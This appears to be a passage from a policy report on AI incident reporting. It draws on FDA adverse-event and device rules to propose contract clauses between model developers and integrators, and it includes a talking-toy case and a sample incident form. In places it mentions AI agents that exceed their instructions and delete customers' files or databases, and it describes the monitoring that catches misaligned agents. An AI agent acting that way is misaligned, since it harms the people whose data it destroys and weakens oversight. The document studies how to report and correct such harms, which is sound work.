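Shared responsibility assumes that the provider and the customer both want the system to be secure. They usually do when an outsider attacks, as in the email theft. But when the customer misuses the service, cloud rules fail in the same way as flags sent only to the customer. FedRAMP's notices would go to the abuser, and a clause modelled on DFARS would rely on the abuser to report itself.

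Cloud rules also define incidents by what happens to data and computer systems. Both FedRAMP's rules and the defence clause might apply if an AI agent corrupts an agency's records. But if a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking their medicine, the systems have worked normally and the data is intact, so a definition borrowed from cloud security would leave out that harm, along with most fraud and bad advice.

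The last difficulty is that no party fully controls how a model behaves. When a hospital leaves a storage folder open, anyone can check the setting and see who chose it. But a chatbot's dangerous answer may result from the developer's training, the integrator's instructions, a document the chatbot retrieved and the user's wording, and the same request may produce a harmless answer the next time. For highly autonomous agents, CoSAI departs from its rule of one accountable party and makes the agent platform's supplier and the application developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour.

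The defence clause requires the contractor that discovers an incident to report it, whoever caused it. If only the company at fault had to report, each company in the chain could wait for the others to establish whose fault it was. An AI reporting rule can also place the duty on the company that discovers the incident, and leave fault to the investigation.

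## Drug adverse-event reporting as a template

Cloud security rules do not cover most of the harm a model does while every system is working normally. Rules for medicines cover that kind of harm, because a drug can injure a patient even when it was made, sold and prescribed correctly. Medicines also pass through several companies before reaching a patient, who may never have contact with the manufacturer.

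These rules depend on adverse-event reports, which describe harm a patient suffered after taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. Companies must pass the reports on without first proving a cause.

### One report, from patient to regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and collects reports about them. The main reporting rule is section 314.80 of the federal food and drug regulations, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (available online at eCFR).

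Suppose a pharmacy chain sells a new tablet under its own name, while another company, the licence holder, has the FDA's approval for it. A patient takes the tablet, develops hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) and goes into hospital. The report could travel as follows:

1. The patient's pharmacist suspects the tablet and tells the chain's head office on 1 March. Patients, doctors and pharmacists may report to a company or directly to the FDA, but for them reporting is voluntary.
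2. The chain has its own reporting duties because its name is on the label as the distributor. It can report to the FDA itself, or it can send all its reports of serious events to the licence holder, each within five calendar days. It takes the second option, so the licence holder must have this report by 6 March. The chain keeps a copy and a record of both dates.
3. The licence holder checks whether the event is both serious and unexpected. Death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and a birth defect all count as serious. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. If both conditions hold, the licence holder must send the FDA a "15-day Alert report" within 15 calendar days of receiving the information, here by 21 March.
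4. The licence holder investigates, for example by asking the hospital for test results, and has 15 days to pass on anything new. If the hospital does not answer, the company should keep a record of its attempts.
5. The FDA adds the report to its database. Since March 2026 this has been the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports as they arrive instead of quarterly. The FDA previously processed about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases.

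Other events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annual. The licence holder must keep its records of all adverse events for 10 years.

De (2018), in *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, reported that 95% of reports reach the FDA through companies and only 5% come directly from patients and professionals. The FDA therefore depends heavily on companies to pass on what they hear. The figures do not prove that patients prefer to contact the manufacturer, because companies must also submit cases from abroad and from medical journals.

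### What makes a report valid

A report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse event, according to FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program*.

"Identifiable" means only that the company can tell a real person exists. FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), the American edition of an international guideline, accepts a patient's age, sex or initials as evidence. The reporter can remain anonymous if the company knows that the reporter exists. A social-media username is not enough on its own, and neither is a message that "twenty patients" fell ill. When an element is missing, the company should try to obtain it.

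This is a low threshold, and an AI version could be equally simple, requiring an affected person or organisation, someone who reports the problem, a suspected model or product, and a description of what happened. A developer could then open a case before anyone has the logs or knows the cause. The FDA's guidance drops the patient requirement for a medication error that someone caught in time, if local rules require a report. An AI scheme would need a similar exception for near misses.

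### Safety-data agreements

Two companies often share a drug. One may make it and the other sell it, or each may sell it in different countries. They sign a safety-data agreement, a contract that sets out how and how quickly they exchange reports, and which of them reports to each regulator. They commonly also compare case lists from time to time, which reveals any report that one company sent and the other never recorded.

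Under the FDA guidance, the licence holder remains ultimately responsible for reporting on time despite the agreement, so the guidance advises partners to keep the exchange period short.

Under the same guidance, the clock starts when any of the licence holder's staff, or a contractor or partner acting on its behalf, has the four elements. If the pharmacy chain in the example were acting on the licence holder's behalf, the clock would start on 1 March and the report would be due on 16 March. If the chain forwarded the details on 6 March, the licence holder would have 10 days left instead of 15.

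On websites and forums that the licence holder controls, the reporting period starts when someone posts the necessary information, even if no employee has read it, so a company can't delay the deadline by neglecting its own forum. The guidance does not expect companies to search platforms that other people run. Although it is not binding, it deals with deliberate ignorance more directly than the American AI laws, whose deadlines depend on what the developer has discovered or learned.

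An AI developer and an integrator could sign a similar agreement. But an integrator normally sells its own product and does not act on the developer's behalf, so its knowledge would not automatically count as the developer's. The pharmacy chain's ordinary duty to forward reports within five days is therefore the closer model.

### The European system

In the EU, patients and professionals can also report to a company or an authority. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps the reports in a shared database, EudraVigilance. Companies have 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction, even if the label already lists it, and 90 days to report a non-serious one that occurred in the EU.

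EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* also provides for licence holders to monitor EudraVigilance, so a company can learn of a reaction that a patient reported only to an authority. The EU's AI Act gives a model's developer no comparable way to see integrators' reports.

Encouraging patients to report adverse reactions changes the mix of reports in a database. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, reports to EudraVigilance increased after new EU legislation in 2012, mainly because patients and other non-professionals reported more non-serious reactions. An AI developer that opens a public reporting form should expect many minor complaints and not take a rise in reports as evidence that its model has become worse.

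### Finding a signal without counting users

A regulator may have 20 reports of liver damage from a drug without knowing how many people took it, so it cannot calculate how often the damage occurs. It can still check whether liver damage makes up an unusually large share of that drug's reports.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, described such a comparison, using the UK's Yellow Card database. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is:

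PRR = share of this drug's reports that concern the event ÷ share of other drugs' reports that concern it

A developer could use the same formula to compare versions of a model. Suppose the event is a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine:

| | Reports of the event | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model version | 20 | 500 | 0.04 |
| All other versions | 40 | 4,000 | 0.01 |

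The ratio is 0.04 ÷ 0.01 = 4, so dangerous doses make up four times as large a share of this version's reports as of the others'.

With only 20 reports, chance could have affected the result. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/20 − 1/500 + 1/40 − 1/4,000), or about 0.27, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.4 to 6.8. The developer's result counts as a signal under the rule used in one study in the EMA's catalogue, which required at least three reports and a lower end of the interval above 1.

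A signal is a reason to investigate, and the ratio of 4 does not mean the version is four times as dangerous. Suppose people used this version in 100 million sessions and the others in 200 million. Both groups then have one dangerous-dose report for every 5 million sessions. The ratio is high only because users of this version report other problems less often, with 5 reports per million sessions compared with 20.

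Unrelated complaints can also hide a real signal. If the version were slow and attracted another 1,500 complaints about speed, dangerous doses would make up 20 of 2,000 reports, or 0.01. The ratio would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear, although the model would be just as likely to recommend a dangerous dose.

Duplicates can create a false signal. If 16 of the 20 reports describe the same widely shared conversation, the developer has only five distinct incidents among 485, and the ratio is about 1. The FDA guidance warns that duplicates distort signal detection, and lists common causes such as a patient and a doctor both reporting the same reaction. De adds that media attention and lawsuits affect how much people report. A newspaper article about one model version could produce the same pattern without any change in the model.

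The categories must also be consistent. Drug companies code reactions with a shared medical dictionary called MedDRA. If one integrator files a dangerous dose under "medical advice" and another files it under "wrong answer", the developer may miscount both.

If a developer compares only its own model versions, a fault they all share would not stand out. Drug regulators avoid much of this problem because their databases contain reports on every company's products. AI developers would have to pool their reports or compare them with a public incident database.

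Evans and colleagues applied the method to British drug reports from 1996 to 1998 and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and 17%, about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. The known reactions show that the method detects real effects, but an AI developer using it would need staff to sort through a similar mixture.

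### How many reactions nobody reports

Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) is the standard review of how many reactions go unreported. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, it compared the reactions researchers found through intensive searches with those reported to local, regional or national systems. The median share of unreported reactions was 94%.

In the middle half of the studies' estimates, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported, so one report could represent anywhere from about six to 50 reactions. A regulator therefore cannot estimate the total number of reactions by multiplying its reports by a fixed number. These rates also do not apply to AI incidents, so a developer would have to measure separately how many of those go unreported.

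Doctors did not reliably report even severe reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median rate for serious reactions was 95%. In 19 studies of particular combinations of a drug and a severe reaction, it was 85%.

Reporting rates vary just as much across individual studies of severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

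A legal duty to report does not necessarily prevent underreporting. Swiss law requires doctors and pharmacists to report serious reactions, but they reported only 3% to 12% of the reactions that put patients in hospital, according to studies cited in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026).

Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler surveyed 1,108 Swiss doctors and pharmacists about reporting adverse drug reactions (*Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists towards the spontaneous reporting system*, 2026). About 90% disagreed that reporting was pointless, yet only about half had ever reported a reaction. Many said reporting took too long (43%) or mentioned legal concerns (24%). More than half wanted clearer guidance on what to report, and the median respondent would spend no more than 10 minutes on a report.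 The respondents were volunteers, so they were probably more interested in reporting than the average Swiss doctor.

Two-thirds of respondents wanted confirmation that their report had arrived, and nearly as many wanted to know how often others had reported the same reaction. A developer could easily give integrators both.

Weber and colleagues searched for adverse drug events instead of waiting for doctors to report them. Four Swiss hospitals had together sent an average of 18 reports a year. The researchers searched the diagnosis codes of about 23,500 admissions from the second half of 2023, read 814 patient files, and confirmed and reported 200 cases. Reading a file typically took one minute, and reporting a confirmed case took eight. At those speeds, the reading and reporting would take about 40 hours.

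The method finds only reactions that hospital staff have already recognised and written down. It is still useful because doctors had not sent this information to the regulator. An integrator could similarly have customers' complaints about a model in its support system, filed under headings such as "refund" or "wrong answer". Searching those headings every week would not depend on a support worker remembering to tell the developer.

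Most of the losses in these studies occur before any company hears of the reaction. Suppose that users report 6 of every 100 AI incidents to an integrator, which forwards 90% of those reports to the developer. The developer learns of 5.4 incidents. Forwarding every report would raise that to 6, while doubling the number of user reports would raise it to 10.8. In this case, a strict contract with the integrator would achieve little unless the product also had a visible button for reporting problems.

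### Active surveillance

Voluntary reports miss many adverse events and can't be used to calculate how often they occur, so the FDA also searches health records. Congress told the agency to develop a system for this in 2007, and the result, Sentinel, went into full operation in 2016 after several years as a pilot.

Insurers and health-care organisations keep their own patients' records and convert them to a common format. When the FDA wants to know whether a drug causes bleeding, for example, it sends them all the same program. Each organisation runs the program on its own records and sends back summary results. The FDA can then compare how often bleeding occurs among people who took the drug and among similar people who took a different drug, without collecting their medical records.

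The anticoagulant dabigatran shows why this is useful. After the drug was approved in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors may have reported bleeding more often with dabigatran than with warfarin, the older alternative, because they were watching the new drug closely. In 2012, the FDA checked insurance and administrative data from the Sentinel pilot and found that new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. A larger FDA study of older patients in 2014 did find more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran, but also fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain.

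Cloud hosts and integrators could run a developer's program on their own logs in the same way and return only counts. This would keep the content away from the developer's staff, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for customer-held records do. In the dangerous-dose example, the number of sessions would have shown that the two groups had the same rate of reports.

Unlike an insurer's records, which contain both the prescription and the later hospital stay, a chatbot's log does not show what happened to the person who followed its advice. Active surveillance would therefore work best for harm that the integrator can see in its own systems, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files or a refund after a wrong booking. For medical advice, someone would have to link the chatbot's records to health records, which would raise much greater privacy problems.

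### Medical devices: reports to the manufacturer

The FDA's medical device rules are closer to what an AI developer needs, because they require organisations further down the chain to inform the manufacturer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply* sets out the duties of hospitals and other "user facilities", and the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* also covers importers.

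| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | FDA and the manufacturer, if known | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |

User facilities include nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices. For importers, the reporting period starts when they learn of the event from any source, including medical journals, according to eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*.

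If an infusion pump injures a patient, the hospital must tell the manufacturer, though it might not tell the regulator directly. Importers must also report malfunctions to the manufacturer, so that it can correct a fault before anyone is injured. An AI law modelled on these rules would require integrators to report serious harm to both the authority and the developer, and dangerous malfunctions to the developer alone.

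A thirty-day reporting deadline would be slow for software, because a faulty AI agent can repeat the same mistake for thousands of customers in an afternoon. Lawmakers could copy the drug rules on who reports to whom but set shorter deadlines.

### Hidden ingredients

A medicine's packaging shows its name, its active ingredient and usually a lot number, so a pharmacist can give these details to the manufacturer. Someone who uses a bank's chatbot may have no way to find out which model produced the answer. They can report that the bank's chatbot gave them false advice, but the model's developer cannot act on the report until the bank identifies the model.

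Missing information about ingredients causes problems in medicine too. Weber and colleagues had to exclude three hospital cases because there was too little information on the drug responsible. In one, the records mentioned only an "Ayurvedic medication".

A patient reporting a problem with the pharmacy chain's tablet does not have to know who holds the licence, because the company on the label knows and must forward the report or deal with it itself. An integrator could do the same if its logs record which model answered each request. An integrator that routes requests among several developers' models would have to check the exact time of the conversation to identify the model.

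Under the FDA guidance, when a medical article names only an active ingredient, each company should presume that the product is its own unless it can rule this out. With AI, the same presumption could lead several developers to open cases about the same chatbot. They would have to remove duplicates later, but they would be less likely to all ignore the report on the assumption that another company was responsible. The presumption would be impractical for vague complaints about "AI", which could involve any model on the market.

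### Changing versions

A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so evidence accumulates. A developer may replace a model within months, and an integrator can change its instructions, tools or data sources at any time. By the time a version has 500 reports, it may be out of use. Combining reports across versions would give a larger sample but could hide a fault that affects only one version.

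Drug reports include the lot number so a company can trace a bad batch. An AI report needs the model version, the date of the integrator's last change and the tools the model could use. If the integrator attaches this information automatically, the user does not have to know it.

Drug reports also record whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it returned when the patient started again. Doctors often cannot ethically give a patient the drug a second time to test this, but engineers can send the same request to the same model version a thousand times and count the dangerous answers. They can do this only if the developer has kept that version and the integrator has kept the request.

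The idea of an "unexpected" event transfers less easily, because it depends on an approved label. A developer might argue that no mistake is unexpected because it had already warned users that its model makes mistakes. But under the drug rule in the eCFR, hepatic necrosis is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis, because necrosis is more severe. By the same logic, a general warning about errors would not cover a chatbot that repeatedly recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine.

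### Deliberate misuse

The American definition of an adverse event includes overdose, whether accidental or intentional, and drug abuse. Including them works reasonably well because the person who misuses a drug is often the one who needs treatment. In Weber and colleagues' study, 56 of the 200 hospital cases were acute drug poisonings.

By contrast, someone who uses a model for fraud harms a stranger and will not report it. Drug reporting is therefore a template for reporting malfunctions and cases where people harm themselves with a model's help, but it offers little against misuse that harms others.

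Under the FDA guidance, companies also record misuse that harmed nobody, but they need to report individual cases only where local rules require it. An unsuccessful attempt to get a model's help with a biological weapon would be far more important to an AI developer than this limited reporting requirement suggests.

American law has a separate system for detecting the diversion of controlled drugs, such as opioids. Distributors must watch for suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones, and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration, much as a cloud host might look for unusual traffic. Monitoring orders does not depend on a victim coming forward, but it reveals less about the harm than an adverse-event report does.

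### Confidentiality

In drug adverse-event reporting, companies can exchange useful information without revealing the patient's identity. The licence holder replaces the patient's name with a code but gives the FDA the name of the person who reported the event. The FDA does not release the names of patients, professionals or hospitals to the public.

An AI report could also replace names with codes, but that may not be enough to protect confidentiality. An engineer often needs the conversation to understand a bad answer, and the conversation may contain a client's legal strategy or a company's source code. A drug report can describe liver failure in a few sentences without revealing such information. Integrators could start with a short description and share the conversation only if the developer cannot reproduce the fault without it.

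Companies may also worry that a report will be used against them in court. Under the American rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that it is one. A developer and an integrator could agree on similar wording, which would make it easier for the integrator to report early. However, a private agreement could not stop an injured customer's lawyer from asking for the report.

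### A regulator for each company in the chain

The FDA can inspect licence holders, the distributors and retailers on a drug's label, and contractors that process reports for them. If a licence holder fails to keep records or submit reports, the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug and take it off the market. So the pharmacy chain in the example has a reason to forward the report even if it would rather not annoy its supplier.

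AI has no close equivalent. Under the American state laws and the EU's AI Act, no authority can punish an integrator for failing to tell a developer that its model injured someone.

The FDA's powers do not cover everyone either, since American doctors and patients report drug reactions voluntarily. Switzerland requires doctors to report them, but they still report few cases. A reporting duty is probably easier to enforce against a few hundred integrators, whose records can be inspected, than against thousands of individual users or doctors.

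Without such a law, a developer has to rely on its contracts. It can require reports and ask to check the integrator's records, but its strongest penalty is to cut off access to the model. That would end the harm from its model in that product, but also the developer's income from the integrator, so an integrator with many customers may doubt that the developer would do it over a missing report.

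## Writing incident reporting into integrator contracts

Anthropic's and OpenAI's public terms do not require integrators to report when a model has harmed someone. A developer that wants these reports has to add its own clauses to the contract.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025 and still applied in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 services agreement with one dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, so an integrator should compare the May clauses with its own copy. Microsoft has a code of conduct for customers of its AI services. Large customers often negotiate private contracts, which may contain clauses that the public terms lack.

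### The integrator's customers

OpenAI makes the integrator "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account", including what people do through the integrator's product. In its safety guidance, OpenAI advises integrators to have users register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces risk further. Anthropic does not prescribe checks on end users, but integrators must answer its "reasonable requests for information", including requests to verify their identity and how they use the model.

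These rules make the integrator answerable for its customers, but the developer still doesn't learn who those customers are. A contract could require the integrator to describe each customer's product, the kind of people who use it, and whether they include children or patients, and to update the description when any of this changes. The developer would not need customers' names. If it knew that an account belonged to a toymaker, it could set its classifiers to treat sexual content there as an emergency.

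### End-user identifiers

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require integrators to use its API "in accordance with the applicable documentation". But the documentation only recommends safety identifiers, the hashed codes that stand for individual end users, so a contract has to require them. Anthropic's commercial terms do not mention safety identifiers.

The clause should also require the integrator to send the same code for a user each time, because OpenAI's identifiers do not carry over between its APIs or between sessions. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI accepts a code for the session, but this code cannot connect two visits by the same person. The integrator should keep the list that matches codes to accounts for at least as long as it keeps other evidence.

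A mistaken block is hard to undo because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. An integrator that must send identifiers can reasonably ask for a way to appeal on a user's behalf.

### The model's name and version

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but the disclosure "does not need to identify Anthropic, Claude, or the model used". Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* also requires customers to disclose that AI produced an output. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement prohibits either party from making "any public statement about its relationship" with the other without written permission, which could discourage an integrator from naming the model.

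An integrator may have good commercial reasons to keep its supplier private. Rather than require it to name the supplier publicly, the contract could require it to record the model and version with every answer and include both in any incident report. This would not help an injured user who wants to contact the developer directly.

### A way for end users to report problems

Microsoft has the firmest rule of the three, requiring its customers to "establish feedback channels that allow users to report abuse or issues" and to respond reasonably to what they receive. OpenAI only advises that users "should generally" have an easy way to report problems, such as an email address or ticket form that a person monitors.

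Anthropic publishes an email address for reports of inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs. Its usage policy covers the end users of other companies' products, but those users are unlikely to write to Anthropic if the product does not mention Claude.

None of these provisions requires the integrator to forward users' reports to the developer. A contract could require the integrator to put a reporting button beside each answer and to attach the request's identification number to each report automatically. It could also specify which reports the integrator must forward.

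### Reportable events and notice periods

Integrators already have to notify developers of attacks. Anthropic's customers must notify it "promptly" if they believe their account has been compromised or is under a denial-of-service or similar attack. OpenAI's customers must promptly report unauthorised access. Integrators must therefore report a stolen key, but these terms don't require them to report that a patient was poisoned after a chatbot gave bad advice. "Promptly" sets no deadline in hours or days.

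AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* says that a customer who receives an abuse report from AWS should acknowledge it within 24 hours, state how many more days the investigation needs, then fix the cause and report back. This is advice in a blog post, and it applies only after AWS has noticed something, but it suggests that a first reply within a day is realistic.

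A contract could define the events by example and set a period for each:

| Event | Example | First notice to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Death, serious injury or immediate danger | A patient goes into hospital after following a chatbot's advice | 24 hours |
| An AI agent exceeds its instructions, with serious effects | An agent deletes a customer's files | 24 hours |
| Misuse that got past the safeguards | A user obtains working malware | 3 days |
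| A near miss | A pharmacist catches a dose ten times too high | 5 working days |
| Minor errors | Wrong opening hours | A monthly count |

For agents, the two companies could count the same kinds of incidents by adopting the categories OpenAI uses in its own alerts: unintended data transfer, unintended data access and unintended destructive activity.

The 24-hour period should start when any employee or contractor of the integrator, including support staff, learns of the event, as in the drug industry's safety-data agreements. Otherwise a complaint could wait in a support queue for weeks before the period began. The first notice may be incomplete. Such a clause would also give the developer more time to prepare any report it owes an authority.

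### Evidence

OpenAI can stop an AI agent's conversation when its monitoring finds that the agent may have misread its instructions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* then tells the integrator to keep its logs of the conversation, including the identifiers of the requests and the tools the agent used, but only as the integrator's own data policies allow. An integrator whose policy is to delete everything after a week could therefore delete these logs on that schedule and still comply.

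Logging on Bedrock is off until the customer turns it on, so a customer may have nothing to preserve. AWS's abuse reports include a small sample of prompt IDs, which are of little use to a customer without logs.

The contract should set a minimum retention period, such as the 90 days after a report required by the US defence department's clause. It should also require the developer to preserve its own copy. Anthropic's terms treat a customer's prompts and outputs as confidential, and each company must destroy the other's confidential information on request unless the law requires it to be kept. For most models, an integrator could apparently ask Anthropic to delete the conversation behind a complaint, but for Covered Models, Anthropic's right to retain data takes precedence. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the end of the agreement. It may keep "Abusive Customer Content",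 but that term might not cover an innocent question that received a dangerous answer.

### Audit

OpenAI's customers can ask once a year for audit reports on OpenAI's security, but the agreement's provisions on customers' duties and on security don't give OpenAI a matching right to inspect an integrator. Anthropic's right to request information comes closer, but it is meant to support compliance with the usage policy, and a model can injure someone even if no one has broken that policy.

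Each year, an independent auditor could compare the integrator's support tickets with the incidents it reported to check whether it is meeting its reporting duty. The auditor could tell the developer only how many reportable tickets the integrator had failed to forward, so that the developer would not read customers' complaints.

### Resellers and other companies down the chain

Anthropic prohibits customers from reselling its services without express approval, and OpenAI prohibits customers from reselling access to their accounts. Both let integrators build their models into products for others, so several companies can still come between the developer and the end user.

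OpenAI already uses a flow-down clause for one feature. Customers who create synthetic voices from text prompts must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and must require their end users to comply with the same rules. A developer could use the same kind of clause to pass on a duty to report incidents. As under the defence clause, the company that discovers an incident could report it directly to the developer and send only the report's number up the contract chain.

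If a gateway replaces the integrator's identifiers with its own, the contract should also require it to forward the developer's questions to the right integrator.

### Suspension

Anthropic may suspend an integrator if it reasonably believes that the integrator "or any User" is breaking its rules, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. OpenAI can first ask the integrator to suspend an end user's account, and may suspend the account itself if the integrator does not act promptly. It can also suspend the integrator for breaking the agreement or OpenAI's policies. Customers can appeal under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*.

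A private contract can differ a lot from the public agreement. Under the version OpenAI negotiated for US government buyers in April 2026, it may suspend those customers only if the law requires it or to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". A breach of its policies is no longer enough. This version also drops the customer's promise to cover OpenAI's legal costs, probably because federal law restricts such open-ended promises. But the duty to notify is unchanged and covers only unauthorised access.

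An incident-reporting contract could require the developer to try the narrowest effective measure, such as blocking one user or switching off one feature, before suspending the product.

### The developer's duty to warn

Developers should also tell integrators about faults they find. Anthropic requires integrators to warn users that outputs may be false or incomplete, but does not promise in its commercial terms to tell integrators about specific faults it finds. OpenAI promises notice when an update materially reduces what its services can do.

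OpenAI's alerts about AI agents are the nearest thing to a warning channel. Its monitoring reviews an agent's reasoning and actions shortly after they occur, so the agent may already have acted when an alert arrives. A subscribed integrator receives an alert number, which it uses to look up the category of the problem, the model and the request. The monitoring does not cover requests made through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. The alerts also cover only the integrator's own agents, so the integrator would not learn from them that a fault in the same model had led a rival's agent to delete a database.

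A fuller clause would require the developer to notify every integrator using an affected version within, say, 48 hours of confirming a dangerous fault, and to suggest a workaround. Early warnings about jailbreaks could help attackers, so the developer might send the workaround first and the details once the fault is fixed. The developer would have much less reason to withhold details about a model that confuses drug doses.

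### The FoloToy case

Kumma is a talking teddy bear for children, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In November 2025, it ran on an OpenAI model. Researchers from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it for the report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* reports that the bear told them where to find knives, pills and matches, and discussed sex in graphic detail.

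The researchers raised some of these subjects themselves. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) reported that they acknowledged a child is unlikely to use the word "kink", but were surprised that the toy kept introducing new explicit topics. AFP reported that some conversations lasted up to an hour. The tests show that the toy could give such answers, but not how many children heard them.

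PIRG announced in a statement on 14 November that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), published on 20 November, dated the suspension to "earlier this week", which is slightly too late. OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules against endangering or sexualising minors apply to every developer using its API, and said "we monitor and enforce them".

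By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. If FoloToy's account had this setting, OpenAI could have read both sides of the conversations, and probably also FoloToy's instructions to the model to speak as a toy. A classifier can check for explicit talk under such instructions. The order of events suggests that PIRG's tests prompted the suspension, but it does not prove that OpenAI's monitoring had missed the toy.

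FoloToy stopped selling the bear, Kumma, for a time. AFP then found on the company's website that the toy was using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI had removed its own model from the toy but could not control what replaced it.

A duty to forward complaints might not have helped here, because small children seldom complain to a manufacturer and parents do not hear every conversation. For products like this, a contract should also require the integrator to test the product before selling it, repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and report any serious failures to the developer.

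### An incident form, filled in

An incident form can be short. When customers contest a block, OpenAI asks for the model, the time and time zone, the request ID and a brief redacted description, and tells them to leave out passwords and proprietary data. An incident report needs the same details, plus some information about the harm.

Suppose a firm called Carewell runs a chatbot for a pharmacy's patients. One patient takes methotrexate for arthritis. Arthritis patients normally take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal.

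| Field | Carewell's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Report | CW-014, first report, sent 4 November 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| 2. Source | The patient's daughter, through the app's reporting button, 3 November, 14:20 UTC. Carewell has her contact details. |
| 3. Person affected | A woman in her sixties, in hospital and stable |
| 4. Product and model | Carewell Chat 3.2, using the developer's September model version through a cloud host. Carewell last changed its instructions on 12 October. |
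| 5. Time and identifiers | 27 October, 18:05 UTC; request 7F31; end-user code 90C2 |
| 6. What happened | The patient asked how to take her methotrexate tablets. The chatbot told her to take them daily. Her prescription was for once a week. |
| 7. Severity | Serious injury. Other patients may be at risk. |
| 8. Possible cause | The chatbot had retrieved a leaflet about a different drug. Unconfirmed. |
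| 9. Action so far | Carewell switched off answers about doses on 3 November and is contacting other patients who asked about methotrexate. |
| 10. Evidence | Conversation, leaflet and settings, kept until 2 February 2027. Carewell can share the conversation without the patient's name. |

Fields 2, 3, 4 and 6 are enough for a first notice, and the others can follow later. Carewell sent this notice less than 19 hours after the daughter's message, before it knew the cause.

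Field 5 lets the developer or cloud host find its own record of the request. If that record is kept for 30 days, it will be deleted on 26 November, which leaves 22 days to put a hold on it. With fields 4 and 8, engineers can send the question to the same model version 1,000 times with the leaflet and 1,000 times without it. If the dangerous answer appears 300 times with the leaflet and never without it, the leaflet triggers the error. The model still failed to detect that the leaflet was about another drug, and other integrators may be giving it similar documents.

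Filling in the form honestly could also give Anthropic or OpenAI grounds to suspend Carewell. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review advice about a medicine's dose before it reaches the patient. The rule exempts explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given, but Carewell would have a weak case for this exemption because its chatbot changed the prescribed dose. Under OpenAI's service terms, its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

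### Why an integrator might stay silent

Carewell also has to consider who would pay if the patient sued. Anthropic's customers must cover claims against Anthropic that relate to the data they supplied or to use that broke the usage policy. OpenAI's public agreement is broader and requires customers to cover any claim related to their application. Neither company's general limit on liability applies to these obligations. Carewell's lawyers might therefore prefer not to create a written report that a chatbot injured someone.

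Losing access to the model could cost even more. Suppose a suspension would cost Carewell $2 million, and reporting the incident carries a 20% chance of suspension. The expected cost of reporting is then $400,000. If Carewell stays silent, suppose the developer has a 10% chance of finding out and, if it does, an 80% chance of suspending the account. The expected cost of silence is then $160,000. On these invented figures, silence costs less than reporting as long as the chance of discovery is below 25%.

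Trade secrets are another worry, because a useful report may reveal the integrator's instructions and data sources. The developer may also compete with the integrator. OpenAI, for example, sells its own ChatGPT for Healthcare.

The public terms leave it unclear how a developer may use incident reports. OpenAI may use "Feedback" without restriction, but may not use a customer's prompts and outputs to improve its services unless the customer agrees. An incident report could count as feedback, customer content or both. If it is feedback, Carewell has little protection. If it contains customer content, OpenAI might need permission before using the conversation to repair the model. A contract should treat incident reports as a separate category and allow the developer to use them to investigate, test and repair the model, but not for marketing or for designing competing products.

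### Protection, intermediaries and access conditions

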